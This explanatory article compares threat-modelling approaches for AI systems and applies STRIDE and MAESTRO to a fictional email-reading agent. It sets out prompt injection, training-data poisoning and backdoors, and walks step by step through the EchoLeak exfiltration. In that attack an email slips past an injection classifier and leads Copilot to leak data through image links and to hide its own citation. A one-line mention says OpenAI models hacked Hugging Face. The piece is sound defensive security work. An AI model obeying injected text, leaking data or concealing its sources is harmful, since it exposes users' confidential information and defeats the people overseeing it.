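# Threat modelling for AI systems: architecture-, asset-, attacker-, scenario- and risk-centric approaches compared

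## What is a threat model, and what do AI systems change?

Threat modelling is a structured search for what could go wrong with a system and what to do about it. Engineers usually do it during design, because a design is easier to change than a finished system. The resulting threat model describes the system, the threats to it, how its makers will respond, and how they will check their work. Much of the modern practice comes from Microsoft engineers' work on ordinary software from about 1999, and many of the methods now used on AI systems derive from theirs.

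The phrase has a second use that causes confusion. Adam Shostack, who worked on threat modelling at Microsoft and later wrote the textbook *Threat Modeling: Designing for Security* (2014), distinguishes two questions. "What's your threat model?" is about requirements, meaning what the system must withstand, while "Have you threat modeled that component?" is about analysing a design. Shostack wrote in *Reinvigorate your Threat Modeling Process* (2008) that people at Microsoft almost always meant the analysis.

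### The basic vocabulary

On a website for booking appointments, the customer records are an asset, which is something whose compromise would matter. A stranger reading those records is a threat. If the login page accepts any password of the right length, that is a vulnerability. The code that fixes the password check is a control, which is a measure that makes a threat less likely or less harmful. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity, and residual risk is the risk that remains after the controls are in place.

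Official definitions are broader and less consistent. The glossary entry *threat* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists more than twenty wordings from NIST's own publications. Most describe a circumstance or event that could harm an organisation or individuals through unauthorised access, through the destruction, disclosure or modification of information, or through denial of service. One defines a threat as the likelihood of a harmful event, which most people would count as part of risk. Some security communities use the word for the attacker, according to Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling*. Defining a threat as a circumstance or event suits AI systems best, because some serious failures involve no attacker.

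ND-ISAC, an information-sharing body for the US defence industry, reproduces NIST's definition of vulnerability, which covers weak procedures as well as weak code. A firm that refunds anyone who emails a plausible complaint has a vulnerability even if its software is flawless.

"Asset" varies the most in meaning among these words. *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020), a glossary from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, includes equipment and personnel. Shostack's 2008 article counts only things that an attacker would want to read, tamper with, or stop their owner from using. These three actions correspond to confidentiality, integrity and availability, which NIST's *Data Confidentiality* (2023) describes as the pillars of information security. Confidentiality means that nobody has disclosed the data without authority, integrity means that nobody has altered it improperly, and availability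 means that the people who need it can use it.

NIST's entry *attack surface* defines the term as the set of points on a system's edge where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. A trust boundary is a line in a system where data or requests pass between parts that are trusted to different degrees, such as a public web form and the database behind it. Shostack's students kept getting stuck on what "trust" meant, so he now says only "boundary". *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, says people use the word informally for the place, the policy that should hold there, and the mechanism that enforces the policy. A team can draw the line and write the policy but still have nothing that enforces them. According to the same post, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models, partly because OpenAI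 had not thought through how its boundaries would work.

### Four questions

Between 2006 and 2014, Shostack reduced threat modelling to four questions. Shostack (2024) defends their exact wording in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, and his reasons show how he wants threat modelling to be done.

The answer to "What are we working on?" is a description of the system. Teams often use a data flow diagram, which shows processes, data stores, outside parties, the flows between them and the trust boundaries, but any picture that gets people to agree will do. Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because a team that must analyse everything it is building ends up reopening old decisions. He prefers "we" to "you" because "you" sounds like a consultant talking.

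The question "What can go wrong?" is worded plainly so that an executive and a programmer can both answer it, even if they disagree on the definition of a threat. Checklists such as STRIDE, which names six types of threat, help teams that have run out of ideas.

When a team asks "What are we going to do about it?", it can choose to mitigate the risk, eliminate it by dropping a feature, transfer it to someone else, or accept it.

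The question "Did we do a good job?" began as a mechanical check that a diagram and some threats existed. It now also covers whether the work was effective and worth the time. Some of Shostack's colleagues prefer "good enough" to "good", which he thinks helps beginners but distracts from the long run.

The four questions are widely used. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling LLMs* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, the research organisation MITRE and the US Food and Drug Administration among their users, though the blog belongs to a firm that sells training in the framework. The questions also help show how much of threat modelling a tool covers. An article in Infosecurity Magazine matches MAESTRO, a layered model of agent systems, to the question of what the team is working on, ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, to what can go wrong, and AIDEFEND, a collection of countermeasures,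 to what to do about it. By this mapping, a team that has worked through all of ATLAS has answered only one of the four questions.

### Five places to begin

The question "What can go wrong?" is too open to answer without a starting point. A team using any of the five approaches answers all four questions, but the approach determines what the team looks at first.

- Architecture-centric threat modelling starts from a diagram of the system. The team goes through the components and the flows between them, looking for ways in which each could fail or come under attack.
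- Asset-centric threat modelling starts from a list of what is worth protecting. For each item, the team works out how someone, or some accident, could expose it, alter it or put it out of use.
- Attacker-centric threat modelling starts from who might attack, what they want and what they are able to do.
- Scenario-centric threat modelling starts from a concrete story, such as a former employee whose password still works, and follows it through the system step by step.
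- Risk-centric threat modelling starts from the losses that would hurt the business most. The team then traces back to the technical events that could cause them and ranks the results.

Shostack's 2008 article explains three of these approaches with a house. People think about their jewellery and photographs (assets), about the picture window and the easily climbed tree (architecture), and about burglars (attackers). The same example can illustrate the other two. A scenario would be a burglar climbing the tree while the family is on holiday, and a risk-centric household would begin with the loss it could not recover from.

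### Where the labels come from

No standards body maintains this list of five approaches. Shostack's article named assets, attackers and software design as "some of the major ways" to approach threat modelling, and *Strategies for Threat Modeling*, a chapter of his 2014 book, lists the same three and recommends software as usually the best focus. *ADMIn* (Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss, 2024), a threat model for AI-based software, reports three families: asset- and impact-centric, attacker- and threat-centric, and software- and system-centric. A Microsoft training page, *Threat Modeling Focused Approaches*, uses the term "system-focused". "Risk-centric" is the self-description of PASTA, a seven-stage method that begins with business objectives. NIST's *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016) describes modelling attack and defence around selected data, and classes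 this as a form of risk assessment. The guide was published as a draft, which NIST was still only planning to finalise in January 2025. Neither Shostack's list nor the one in *ADMIn* includes a scenario-centric approach, so that label has the weakest claim to be a recognised school.

*So, what even is Threat Modelling?* (2026), by Liz James of the security consultancy NCC Group, divides threat modelling by purpose into five "lenses", each tied to an objective and a stage in a system's life. Compliance staff want a risk register and a paper trail, usually updated annually. Security engineers want to redesign the system to remove whole classes of threat, preferably before launch. Attack path mapping means looking for the easiest route through a live system. Detection engineering is about whether anyone would notice an attack, particularly on a weakness that the business has decided to accept.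 The product lens covers abuse of features that work as intended, such as a reseller automating the checkout to buy up scarce stock.

James's five lenses do not match the five starting points one to one. Security engineering resembles the architecture-centric approach and attack path mapping resembles the attacker-centric one, but detection engineering has no counterpart among the starting points, and no lens is specifically about assets. James writes from consulting experience and offers no survey. Still, the lenses explain a dispute that the five starting points do not. When a compliance analyst demands a design-stage template for a system already in operation, the result is friction and a useless document, whatever the template's starting point. James finds that every lens involves simplifying the system, imagining how it could fail, and deciding which failures deserve attention.

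Many methods fit two labels at once, so a label is a fair guide to where a method begins but not to everything it contains. STRIDE is the classic checklist for going through a diagram, yet Mauri and Damiani (2022) call their version of it "asset-centered" in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*. They examine how each information asset in the machine-learning process could fail, as Kumar and colleagues explain, and then translate the failures into STRIDE's categories. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) also presents its method as asset-centric, this time for agents that execute code and interact with external systems.

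### What AI changes

A programmer can point to the line of code that makes a booking site refuse a date in the past. Nobody can do that for a language model, whose behaviour comes from its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts to fit a body of text. An attacker can therefore alter the model's behaviour by tampering with its training data. Kumar and colleagues sort AI-specific attacks by whether they target the data, the model or the inputs. An attacker may add false examples to a dataset, reconstruct a model by querying it, or craft an input that the model misclassifies. Ordinary testing can miss tampering that happens during training. A history of the field by AI Engineer describes BadNets, research from 2017 in which an attacker who controlled the training process made a model respond to a hidden trigger but behave normally in tests. An attacker may need only about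 250 poisoned documents across a very wide range of model sizes, according to research cited in *PHANTOM-B*, Shostack's (2026) checklist of threats from language models.

Language models also take instructions and data through the same channel. SQL injection is an older, similar problem, in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and the site runs it. Programmers prevent this by sending commands and data to the database separately. Language models have no such separation, so the developer's instructions, the user's question and any document the system fetches all arrive as one stream of text.

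Prompt injection, a term proposed by the programmer Simon Willison, exploits this. It is text from an untrusted source that a language model follows as if it were an instruction. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into a chatbot. In the indirect form, the attacker leaves it in a web page, an image or a document for a model to read. Shostack's own website contains a harmless example, a hidden comment telling any model that summarises the page to praise his training courses. He also imagines an expense claim that includes a story about a kindly grandmother who always approved such things. The claim goes to a system in which a language model makes the decision and nothing else checks it. Kumar and colleagues apply the term "prompt injection" to users who persuade a chatbot to bypass its content filters, which many people would call jailbreaking.

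Shostack considers prompt injection "currently unsolvable". Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, a risk assessment method for AI agents, write that existing defences lower the chance that an injection succeeds but cannot remove it. A threat model therefore cannot assume that a patch will fix the problem. The harm from a successful injection depends on what the model is able to do when it follows an attacker's instructions.

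The same input can also produce different outputs on different occasions, so one successful test proves little. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* (2026) says that a behaviour that appears once in a million interactions may appear thousands of times a day in a product with users worldwide. Failures are also hard to reproduce, which makes their causes slower to find.

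An agent is a language model that plans and acts through tools such as email, a database or a shell (a text interface for running commands on a computer). It can therefore act on a wrong answer. Many agents also keep a memory between sessions, so a bad input in one session can affect later ones. These failures don't require an attacker, and Microsoft asks threat modellers to cover accidents too, including those caused by people trusting an output they should have checked.

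Sources disagree about how far these changes upset the older methods. Microsoft holds that the new attack surfaces "do not map cleanly to classic threat models". Shostack replies, in effect, that data flow diagrams can show language models without new notation. Writing for Shostack's firm, Dandy keeps the four questions in *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption* (2026) but concedes that boundaries are fuzzier. These positions are closer than they sound, because a diagram can show that text flows from an inbox to a model but not whether the model will treat that text as an instruction. Microsoft does overstate the contrast when it claims that traditional threat modelling assumes complete mitigation, since accepting a risk has long been one of the answers to "What are we going to do about it?".

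### Training a model, operating one, or calling one

Most organisations that use AI did not build the model and know little about how it was built. Kumar and colleagues complain that practitioners fall back on what the vendor tells them or on haphazard lists of threats. Shostack argues in a paper on power in threat modelling that outsiders differ from a system's creators in their access to information, their skills and their choices. A team's analysis must therefore fit what that team can see and change.

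*Strategy for threat modeling AI*, from the Shostack + Friends Blog, distinguishes between a team training its own model, running one that someone else trained (such as a model downloaded from Hugging Face), and calling one through a provider's API.

Suppose three companies each run a customer-service chatbot. The company that trained its own model has the broadest threat model, which covers where the data came from, who could have altered it, who can reach the training machines and who can copy the weights. The company that downloaded a model cannot change the training data, but it still has to decide whether to trust the file, secure the computers that run it, and put its own safety tools around the chatbot. The company that calls an API has no weights to guard, but every call sends information to an outside firm, so its threat model must also include disclosure to the provider. It cannot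 repair a poisoned dataset either. Shostack observes in *PHANTOM-B* that a caller can take the training data into account only when choosing a model, and inherits the biases of the people who collected and filtered it.

A team's situation also affects which reference works are useful. Shostack's blog recommends a risk analysis from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning for teams that train models, and describes ATLAS as better suited to teams that operate or call them. Kumar and colleagues suspect that asset-centric methods suit developers and vendors better than organisations that use AI, but they argue for this without testing it.

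### The booking assistant

Van hamme and colleagues demonstrate their method on a small example that has most of the features described above. In it, a solo developer runs an online booking platform for business customers and uses OpenClaw, an open-source personal AI agent, to help with the work. The business is fictional, but the set-up follows OpenClaw's documented capabilities and default settings, plus an email plugin, a common addition.

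The agent runs on the developer's workstation. The developer sends it instructions through the messaging app Telegram, such as to check the latest sign-ups, find out why a customer is getting errors, or deploy a fix to the test site. Through the plugin, the agent also reads customers' support emails and answers them on the developer's behalf. The language model is Anthropic's Claude, which OpenClaw calls through an API, so the developer does not control its training.

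One agent has all the tools, so it can run shell commands, read and change files, browse the web, send messages across channels, and store and search a long-term memory. It does all this without asking a human to confirm its actions. Its workspace contains the product's source code, the deployment scripts and a settings file with the database password and the keys to outside services.

The platform's live database holds customer details, bookings and invoices. The agent queries it by running database commands in the shell. The public web application, a background process that handles payments, and a reporting dashboard also depend on this database.

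OpenClaw has a central process, the gateway, that passes everything between the messaging channels, the language model and the tools. OpenClaw can confine shell commands and file operations to a sandbox, a container with limited access to the rest of the machine. The browser and the messaging tool run outside the sandbox, on the gateway's side. In this deployment the sandbox is off, which is the default.

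## What does starting from the architecture reveal and miss?

Architecture-centric threat modelling turns a system description, such as the booking assistant's, into a diagram and examines it piece by piece. The best-known version comes from Microsoft, where Praerit Garg and Loren Kohnfelder documented the first method in 1999. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) describes a later form with four steps, which are to draw the system, list the threats, choose mitigations and check the work. Microsoft meant it for engineers who were not security experts. Brainstorming had been hard to repeat, and nobody could tell whether a session had covered everything.

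### Drawing the system

On a data flow diagram, a process is running code, a data store is data at rest, and an external entity is any outside person or system. Dotted lines mark trust boundaries. A typical diagram at Microsoft had between 10 and 150 elements.

*Threat Modeling* (Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, 2006), Microsoft's explanation of the method, gives rules for spotting a bad diagram. One is that every data store needs someone who writes to it and someone who reads it. The first diagram of the paper's example, a system that collects accounting files from sales staff, breaks this rule because figures go into a database and nobody reads them. The readers belong in the diagram even if a designer might call them out of scope, because whoever reads the figures can also leak them.

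They also recommend drawing everything beyond a boundary as a plain external entity, since an attacker doesn't have to use the software the team wrote for that side. On the booking assistant's diagram, the far side of the email plugin is therefore just "customer". The team should not assume that messages come from a normal mail program or contain only what a person would see on screen.

A diagram of an AI system needs an extra box for prompt assembly, which Microsoft now advises teams to treat as a security boundary. Before each call to Claude, OpenClaw combines the developer's Telegram message with whatever else the task needs, such as a customer's email, notes from long-term memory and the output of earlier commands. These texts come from people with very different rights, and a diagram with only an arrow from "agent" to "Claude" hides this difference. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling*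 adds memory access, tool calls and human approval points to the list of things to draw. The booking assistant has no approval points, which is easier to notice on a diagram than in a written description.

### STRIDE by element and by interaction

With the diagram finished, the team looks for six kinds of threat. Each one defeats a property that the system ought to have.

- Spoofing defeats authentication, as when a stranger writes to support under a customer's name.
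- Tampering defeats integrity, as when someone changes the price on an invoice.
- Repudiation means that someone can act and plausibly deny it. A customer cancels a booking, later claims not to have done so, and no log settles the matter.
- Information disclosure defeats confidentiality, as when one customer sees another's bookings.
- Denial of service defeats availability, so the site stops taking bookings.
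- Elevation of privilege defeats authorisation, as when a customer manages to run commands that only the developer may run.

Applying all six STRIDE categories to every element would waste time. Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard went through vulnerabilities that Microsoft had already dealt with and found that the threats cluster by type of element. In the variant based on this finding, STRIDE per element, a process gets all six categories. Data flows and data stores get tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and external entities get spoofing and repudiation. A data store that holds logs also gets repudiation, because an attacker might delete the evidence. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* adds that each category has standard mitigations, so a team that has named the category already has a list of possible fixes.

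A diagram with *p* processes, *s* stores, *f* flows and *e* external entities produces 6*p* + 3*s* + 3*f* + 2*e* questions. Two processes, one store and one external entity produce 17, and each flow between them adds three more. The pairing of elements and threats reflects the kinds of flaw for which Microsoft issued updates. Shostack does not claim that it holds everywhere, and he expected other organisations to extend or replace it.

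STRIDE per interaction considers a source, a flow and a destination together. The team asks what could go wrong when the model sends the shell a command, rather than how someone could tamper with the shell. Sion, Wuyts and colleagues call the two approaches "fundamentally different" in *Interaction-based Privacy Threat Elicitation*. Researchers have tested which one finds more threats in less time, but four parts of the booking assistant are enough to show how the questions differ.

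| Part | Kind of element | Examples from STRIDE per element | What an interaction adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email plugin | Process (all six) | Spoofing: a stranger poses as a customer. Denial of service: a flood of messages. | Plugin to model: a stranger's text joins the developer's instructions. |
| Claude, behind an API | External entity (two) | Spoofing: a false server poses as the provider. Repudiation: no record shows what the model returned. | Model to shell: the model's output runs as a command and nobody confirms it. |
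| Shell tool | Process (all six) | Elevation of privilege: an outsider gets a command run. Information disclosure: a command prints the database password. | Shell to database: one query can read every customer's records. |
| Customer database | Data store (three) | Tampering: false bookings. Information disclosure: copied records. Denial of service: a query that ties up the server. | Database to shell: records go into output that the model will read. |

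The denial-of-service entry for the database comes from an example in Van hamme and colleagues. Instructions on a web page lead the agent to run a query that pairs every booking with every other booking. With 10,000 bookings, the query produces 100 million rows, and the booking site goes down because it shares the database.

The row for Claude shows a weakness of the per-element variant. Claude is outside the developer's control, so it counts as an external entity, for which the checklist has only spoofing and repudiation. A team that follows the rule strictly never asks whether someone could tamper with the model's instructions. If the team draws the model as a process instead, all six categories apply, including tampering. Both drawings are defensible, but a beginner has no way of knowing how much the choice affects which threats the team considers. STRIDE per interaction has less of this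 problem, because the text passes from the plugin to the model however the team classifies the model.

### What Microsoft, the Cloud Security Alliance and OWASP added for AI

Microsoft first extended the method to machine learning before language-model agents were common. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* so that security engineers and data scientists could review a system together without learning each other's field. They changed trust boundaries most, by advising teams to assume that someone has already poisoned their training data and compromised the supplier. The training data and the machines that hold it therefore belong on the diagram.

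The guidance lists questions for the review. How would the team know that someone had tampered with the data? Can the team return to an earlier version of the model? Does the model give out raw confidence scores that an outsider could record and use to copy it? Could another company put its own front end on the model and use it to harm people? These are good questions for a firm that trains a model, but few of them help the developer of the booking assistant, who rents one. The guidance also has no entry for a model that follows instructions in somebody's email. Its nearest entry is "neural net reprogramming", in which a specially crafted query makes a model perform a task its makers did not intend.

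MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome), the Cloud Security Alliance's method for AI agents, replaces the single diagram with seven layers. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) lists typical threats for each layer, and a team using the method works out which apply to its system.

| Layer | Typical threats | In the booking assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | Inputs that fool the model, theft of the model, hidden triggers | Claude |
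| 2. Data operations | Poisoning, theft of data, corrupted retrieval | Customer database, long-term memory |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Malicious code in libraries | OpenClaw, email plugin |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Compromised containers, hijacked computing power | The developer's workstation, with the sandbox off |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | False data in monitoring, secrets in logs | Nothing in the published configuration |
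| 6. Security and compliance | Attacks on AI security tools, breaches of regulation | Nothing in the published configuration |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Impersonation, misuse of tools, manipulated goals | Customers, email, Telegram |

The blank rows are useful because they show that nothing in the published configuration monitors the agent. A diagram of the existing parts would not show this gap.

After examining each layer, the team looks for threats that cross layers. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into a container (layer 4) and uses that access to put malicious data in the agent's data store (layer 2), which corrupts the next update of the model (layer 1). Other cross-layer threats include supply-chain attacks, leaks through another layer, and a distorted goal that spreads from agent to agent. The team then ranks the threats by likelihood and impact, plans mitigations and monitors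 the result.

The lists need trimming, since Layer 7 alone has thirteen threats, and several concern agent marketplaces and registries that a solo developer doesn't use. Yet none of the seven lists names prompt injection, though they include related threats such as goal manipulation. Huang covers prompt injection later, under a heading on conversational agents. The method gives examples of cross-layer threats but no procedure for tracing them, so the team has to work out the hardest part itself.

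OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, has a *Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*. In *Threat modeling agentic AI*, Schneider (2026) reports that the guide covers threats the older frameworks were not meant to capture and singles out four factors: non-determinism, autonomy, agent identity management and communication between agents. Schneider uses these factors as a final check for gaps. The first three matter even with a single agent. Identity is a particular problem for the booking assistant, because it answers customers on the developer's behalf and uses the developer's credentials.

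### Which AI threats fit STRIDE?

Huang accepts that STRIDE is a solid start for threats such as data tampering and denial of service. He argues, however, that it lacks the scope for adversarial machine learning and data poisoning, handles an agent's self-chosen behaviour poorly, and does not explicitly cover interactions between agents. The article compares six frameworks by description without applying any of them to a system, so it does not test these objections.

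The criticism about adversarial machine learning is the weakest, because STRIDE's categories can describe these attacks. Data poisoning is tampering with training data, and copying a model through its API is a form of information disclosure. Marshall and colleagues had already listed a "traditional parallel" for each of eleven attacks. When an input makes a model return the attacker's chosen answer, they compare it to elevation of privilege, since the attacker now controls the model. They compare random misclassification to denial of service, and the recovery of private training data to information disclosure. MAESTRO's own lists also contain many STRIDE threats. Denial of service appears in four of the seven layers, and the lists also include repudiation, data tampering and impersonation.

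Some of the parallels are strained, though. For model stealing, Marshall and colleagues suggest "read-only tampering" and information disclosure, followed by a question mark. They compare a model with a hidden backdoor to a compromised software update, which is a kind of incident rather than a STRIDE category. They class the attack that reveals whether a person's record was in the training data as a privacy problem. They treat reprogramming a model simply as abuse, to be handled by closing the offender's account.

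A threat can also fit a category whose standard mitigations don't address it. For example, someone may publish false web pages and wait for a company to train on them. This is tampering, but the usual defences, which control who may write to a file or a database, don't prevent it. Mauri and Damiani's adaptation, STRIDE-AI, is one attempt to redefine the categories for machine learning.

Huang's argument about autonomy is stronger. Microsoft's *threat modeling again what does stride have to do with threat modeling* rests on the premise that any given data flow diagram has a static set of threats. The premise holds for a payment process that makes the same calls in the same order every time. But the booking assistant's model chooses its tools as it runs, so one diagram covers both reading an email and deploying code. The threats to each element may stay the same, but a list made element by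 element leaves out their combinations.

Threats without an attacker fit the six categories worst. In an example from Van hamme and colleagues, a developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent writes a database command that omits the condition "unpaid", so it cancels every booking older than 90 days. Customers get cancellation notices for bookings they have paid for, and the payment process tries to refund them. A team could file this under tampering because the damage is to integrity. But the developer made a legitimate request and the agent had permission to run the command, so a reviewer looking for an attacker would not find one. Overreliance, bias, and collusion between agents that each stay within their permissions fit even less well than this example.

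### EchoLeak

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot is a harder test because the system was real and had several defences. Copilot answers employees' questions from their organisation's material using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. The documents can come from the employee's mailbox, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could extract this material by sending an email. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

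*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the researchers' account of the attack. They used an email containing instructions for the model, worded as if for the human recipient, which got it past Microsoft's classifier for prompt injection. When the recipient later asked Copilot a question, the retrieval step fetched the email along with internal documents. The model followed the email's instructions and put sensitive details into the web address of an image in its answer. A filter should have removed links to outside sites, but it missed the form of link the researchers used.

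The employee's browser then tried to load the image. A security policy limited the browser to approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch content from other addresses on request, and the data reached the researchers' server through it. The employee did not have to click on anything. The email had also steered Copilot away from citing it, so the answer did not show that the email was involved.

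A "zero-click" attack can still depend on something the victim does. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) assumes, among other things, that the employee uses Copilot at least occasionally. This is a modest assumption, since Copilot is there for employees to use. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, disclosed it on 11 June, and knows of no affected customers.

Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database used the same formula to score the flaw's severity, but they disagreed on a point of architecture, namely whether the flaw crosses a security boundary. Microsoft gave it 9.3 out of 10 and the National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to the flaw's entry in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). Both assumed an attack over the network that needs no account and no action by the user, and both rated the loss of confidentiality as high. Microsoft also counted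 some loss of integrity and, more importantly, a change of "scope", which means that a flaw in one component does harm beyond that component's own security boundary. The National Vulnerability Database counted neither.

EchoLeak had precedents. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in the same product from February 2024, in which a phishing email led Copilot to search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link. That attack required the user to click, and Microsoft fixed it in July 2024. Within about six months, Aim's researchers had a version that needed no click. Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. A team reviewing Copilot's design in late 2024 could therefore have known what kind of attack to look for.

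### Can every part pass while the path leaks?

Schneider uses EchoLeak to argue against reviewing a system component by component, and imagines a STRIDE review of a company's AI assistant. Mailbox access requires authentication and is limited in scope. The retrieval step filters what it fetches. Only authorised people can reach the model and its system prompt, and the tools are on an explicit list with permission checks. Every component passes, but an attack like EchoLeak still succeeds because the attacker leads the system through a series of steps that its designers allowed. Schneider thinks STRIDE has no natural place for text that influences later reasoning, causes that span several components, or legitimate functions that do harm in combination.

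Hernan and colleagues acknowledged most of this from the start. In 2006 they wrote that they could not prove a system secure by securing its components. They noted that parts that are each immune to spoofing might not be immune once joined, and that threats frequently appear only when systems combine. Treating a completed checklist as proof of security therefore claims more for the method than they did.

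EchoLeak also doesn't fit well as an example of a system in which every part works as designed. The link filter missed links it was meant to remove, and the Teams service, which was on the approved list, fetched addresses that were not. Ravia counts three distinct vulnerabilities in the main chain, and some of them are ordinary web security problems. A competent review of the filter or the Teams service might well have found its flaw. Schneider's hypothetical review could not have found either flaw, because it stops at the tools and leaves out the output filter and the browser. STRIDE's apparent failure is therefore partly due to an incomplete diagram.

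The central step of the attack does support Schneider. The model's input contains both an outsider's email and confidential documents, but no component is broken at that point, since employees want Copilot to read both. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. Ravia compares it to a program with few rights getting a more privileged program to open files for it. Ravia wants a more specific name because "prompt injection" covers too much. Programmers, for example, developed a specific defence against stack overflows once they had distinguished them from buffer overflows in general.

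Schneider also offers a counterargument, that STRIDE does expose EchoLeak if the team applies it to the whole attack path. Suppose the team treats the route from the email to the attacker's server as one flow. The outsider's words get the authority of the employee's (spoofing) and alter the task the model is carrying out (tampering). The missing citation makes the attack hard to trace (repudiation). Confidential documents leave the organisation (information disclosure). Someone with no access to Copilot directs it with the employee's access (elevation of privilege). Every STRIDE category except denial of service applies.

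So the categories are adequate for EchoLeak, and the hard part is choosing the path. The path is easy to draw now that Aim has published it, but beforehand a team would have had to pick it out from many others. The booking assistant has five kinds of tool (shell, files, browser, messages and memory), which gives 5⁴ = 625 possible sequences of just four calls. STRIDE per interaction does not solve this because it covers only interactions between adjacent elements on the diagram. It would flag the email entering the prompt and the image request going out, but as two separate findings.

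A quicker check ignores the order of the steps. The team marks every place where outsiders' text enters, every store of private data, and every way data can leave the system. It then checks whether a single run of the agent can touch all three, a combination that Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) breaks EchoLeak down in much the same way, into an attacker's email, access to the organisation's content, a model that follows instructions in retrieved text, and an outbound path. The booking assistant fails the check because it receives customer email, has access to a customer database, and can send data out through the shell, the browser and the messaging tool. The check shows that a leak is possible but not how it would happen. To work that out, Schneider walks through scenarios, using five zones of an agent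 as a guide.

### Coverage, redesign and what the diagram leaves out

The main strength of starting from the architecture is that a team examines parts of the system that nobody was worried about. A developer who fears prompt injection will think of the email plugin without any method, but may never ask what happens when a command prints the database password into text that the model reads. Tracing the data flows through the diagram would lead them to that question. The procedure is also repeatable, so two people with the same diagram at least start from the same questions.

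Its other strength is that it encourages redesign, which Shostack ranks first among the responses to a threat, ahead of standard mitigations, custom ones and accepting the risk. Microsoft (2025) makes a related distinction between probabilistic and deterministic defences against indirect prompt injection. A probabilistic defence, such as a classifier, makes an attack less likely to succeed, while a deterministic one guarantees that a particular attack will fail whatever the model does. Copilot's link filter was an attempt at a deterministic defence, but it depended on recognising every way of writing a link. According to *Trust No AI*, Amazon stopped displaying links altogether after a similar leak in its assistant Amazon Q for Business. That prevents all attacks through clickable links, but it also removes a useful feature.

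The developer of the booking assistant could do something comparable by having a separate agent, with no shell or database access, read customer email. No email, however worded, could then make that agent copy the customer records. But the agent also could not look up why the customer is getting errors. Microsoft lists the general drawbacks of such controls as added complexity, slower responses and the work of reviewing and approving actions.

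The approach can find only threats to what is on the diagram. In 2008, Shostack's list of open problems included comparing models with code to find entry points or connections missing from the diagram. AI agents make this harder because important parts of the system may belong to someone else. ShadowLeak, a 2025 attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, began with an email containing hidden instructions. Because the request that carried the data out came from the provider's servers, the victim's browser and company monitoring might show no trace of it, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. The booking assistant can leak data by a route that is just as easy to overlook. Van hamme and colleagues point out that the agent can put customer data into the address of an image in a Telegram reply, and the developer's Telegram app fetches the image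 automatically. A team that draws Telegram only as a source of instructions will miss this route.

The diagram also does not show what matters to the business. Per-element STRIDE produces the same three threat categories for the live customer database as for a folder of old test data. Hernan and colleagues allow some ranking of risks along the way, but warn that engineers far from the customer are poor judges of what the customer can tolerate. Microsoft tried to add a scoring system, DREAD, to its method. Shostack complained that it produced numbers without defining their scales, which made judgement look like calculation.

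## What does starting from the assets reveal and miss?

A team that starts from the assets lists what is worth protecting before it looks for threats. It can therefore give the live customer database more attention than a folder of old test data from the outset. The team won't examine an asset it left off the list, so the approach's success depends mostly on how the team drew up the list.

### Lists of AI assets

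ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, published an early list of AI assets in *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020). The list has six categories: data, models, actors, processes, tools and artefacts. The data category has ten entries, including raw data, labelled data and validation data. The report also catalogues 74 threats and the assets each one affects. ENISA warned that listing AI assets was an ongoing task that would need time to mature, and the list predates the use of language-model agents with access to a shell and a mailbox.

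*Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems* (Karagjaur, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, lists seven business assets, such as training data and model parameters, and seven system assets, such as the hardware that runs the model. It then maps 24 threats to them. Karagjaur compared the asset list with a real model, Mistral Small 3.1, and gave the list 0.93 out of 1 for completeness. That score measures how many of the listed system assets exist in the real system. It does not account for assets that the real system has but the list lacks, which are the more dangerous kind of gap.

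In *Threat Modeling for AI*, Intel researchers Jose Rodrigo Sanchez Vicarte, Marcin Spoczynski and Mostafa Elsaid use a shorter list, sorting everything specific to AI into eight types.

- Inputs are whatever the model processes, including the user's question, earlier conversation, retrieved documents, and the descriptions and results of tools.
- Outputs are the model's answers, its error messages and the tool calls it makes.
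- Output details are extra information about an answer, such as a confidence score or an explanation.
- Datasets include those for training, for validation and for retrieval.
- Model parameters are the weights, the temporary values that arise while the model runs, and the updates made during training.
- Validation or monitoring criteria are the rules for judging the data or the model.
- Validation or monitoring results are the findings, which can tell an attacker where the model is weak.
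- Hyperparameters are settings that people choose for the model, the data processing or the training, such as the learning rate.

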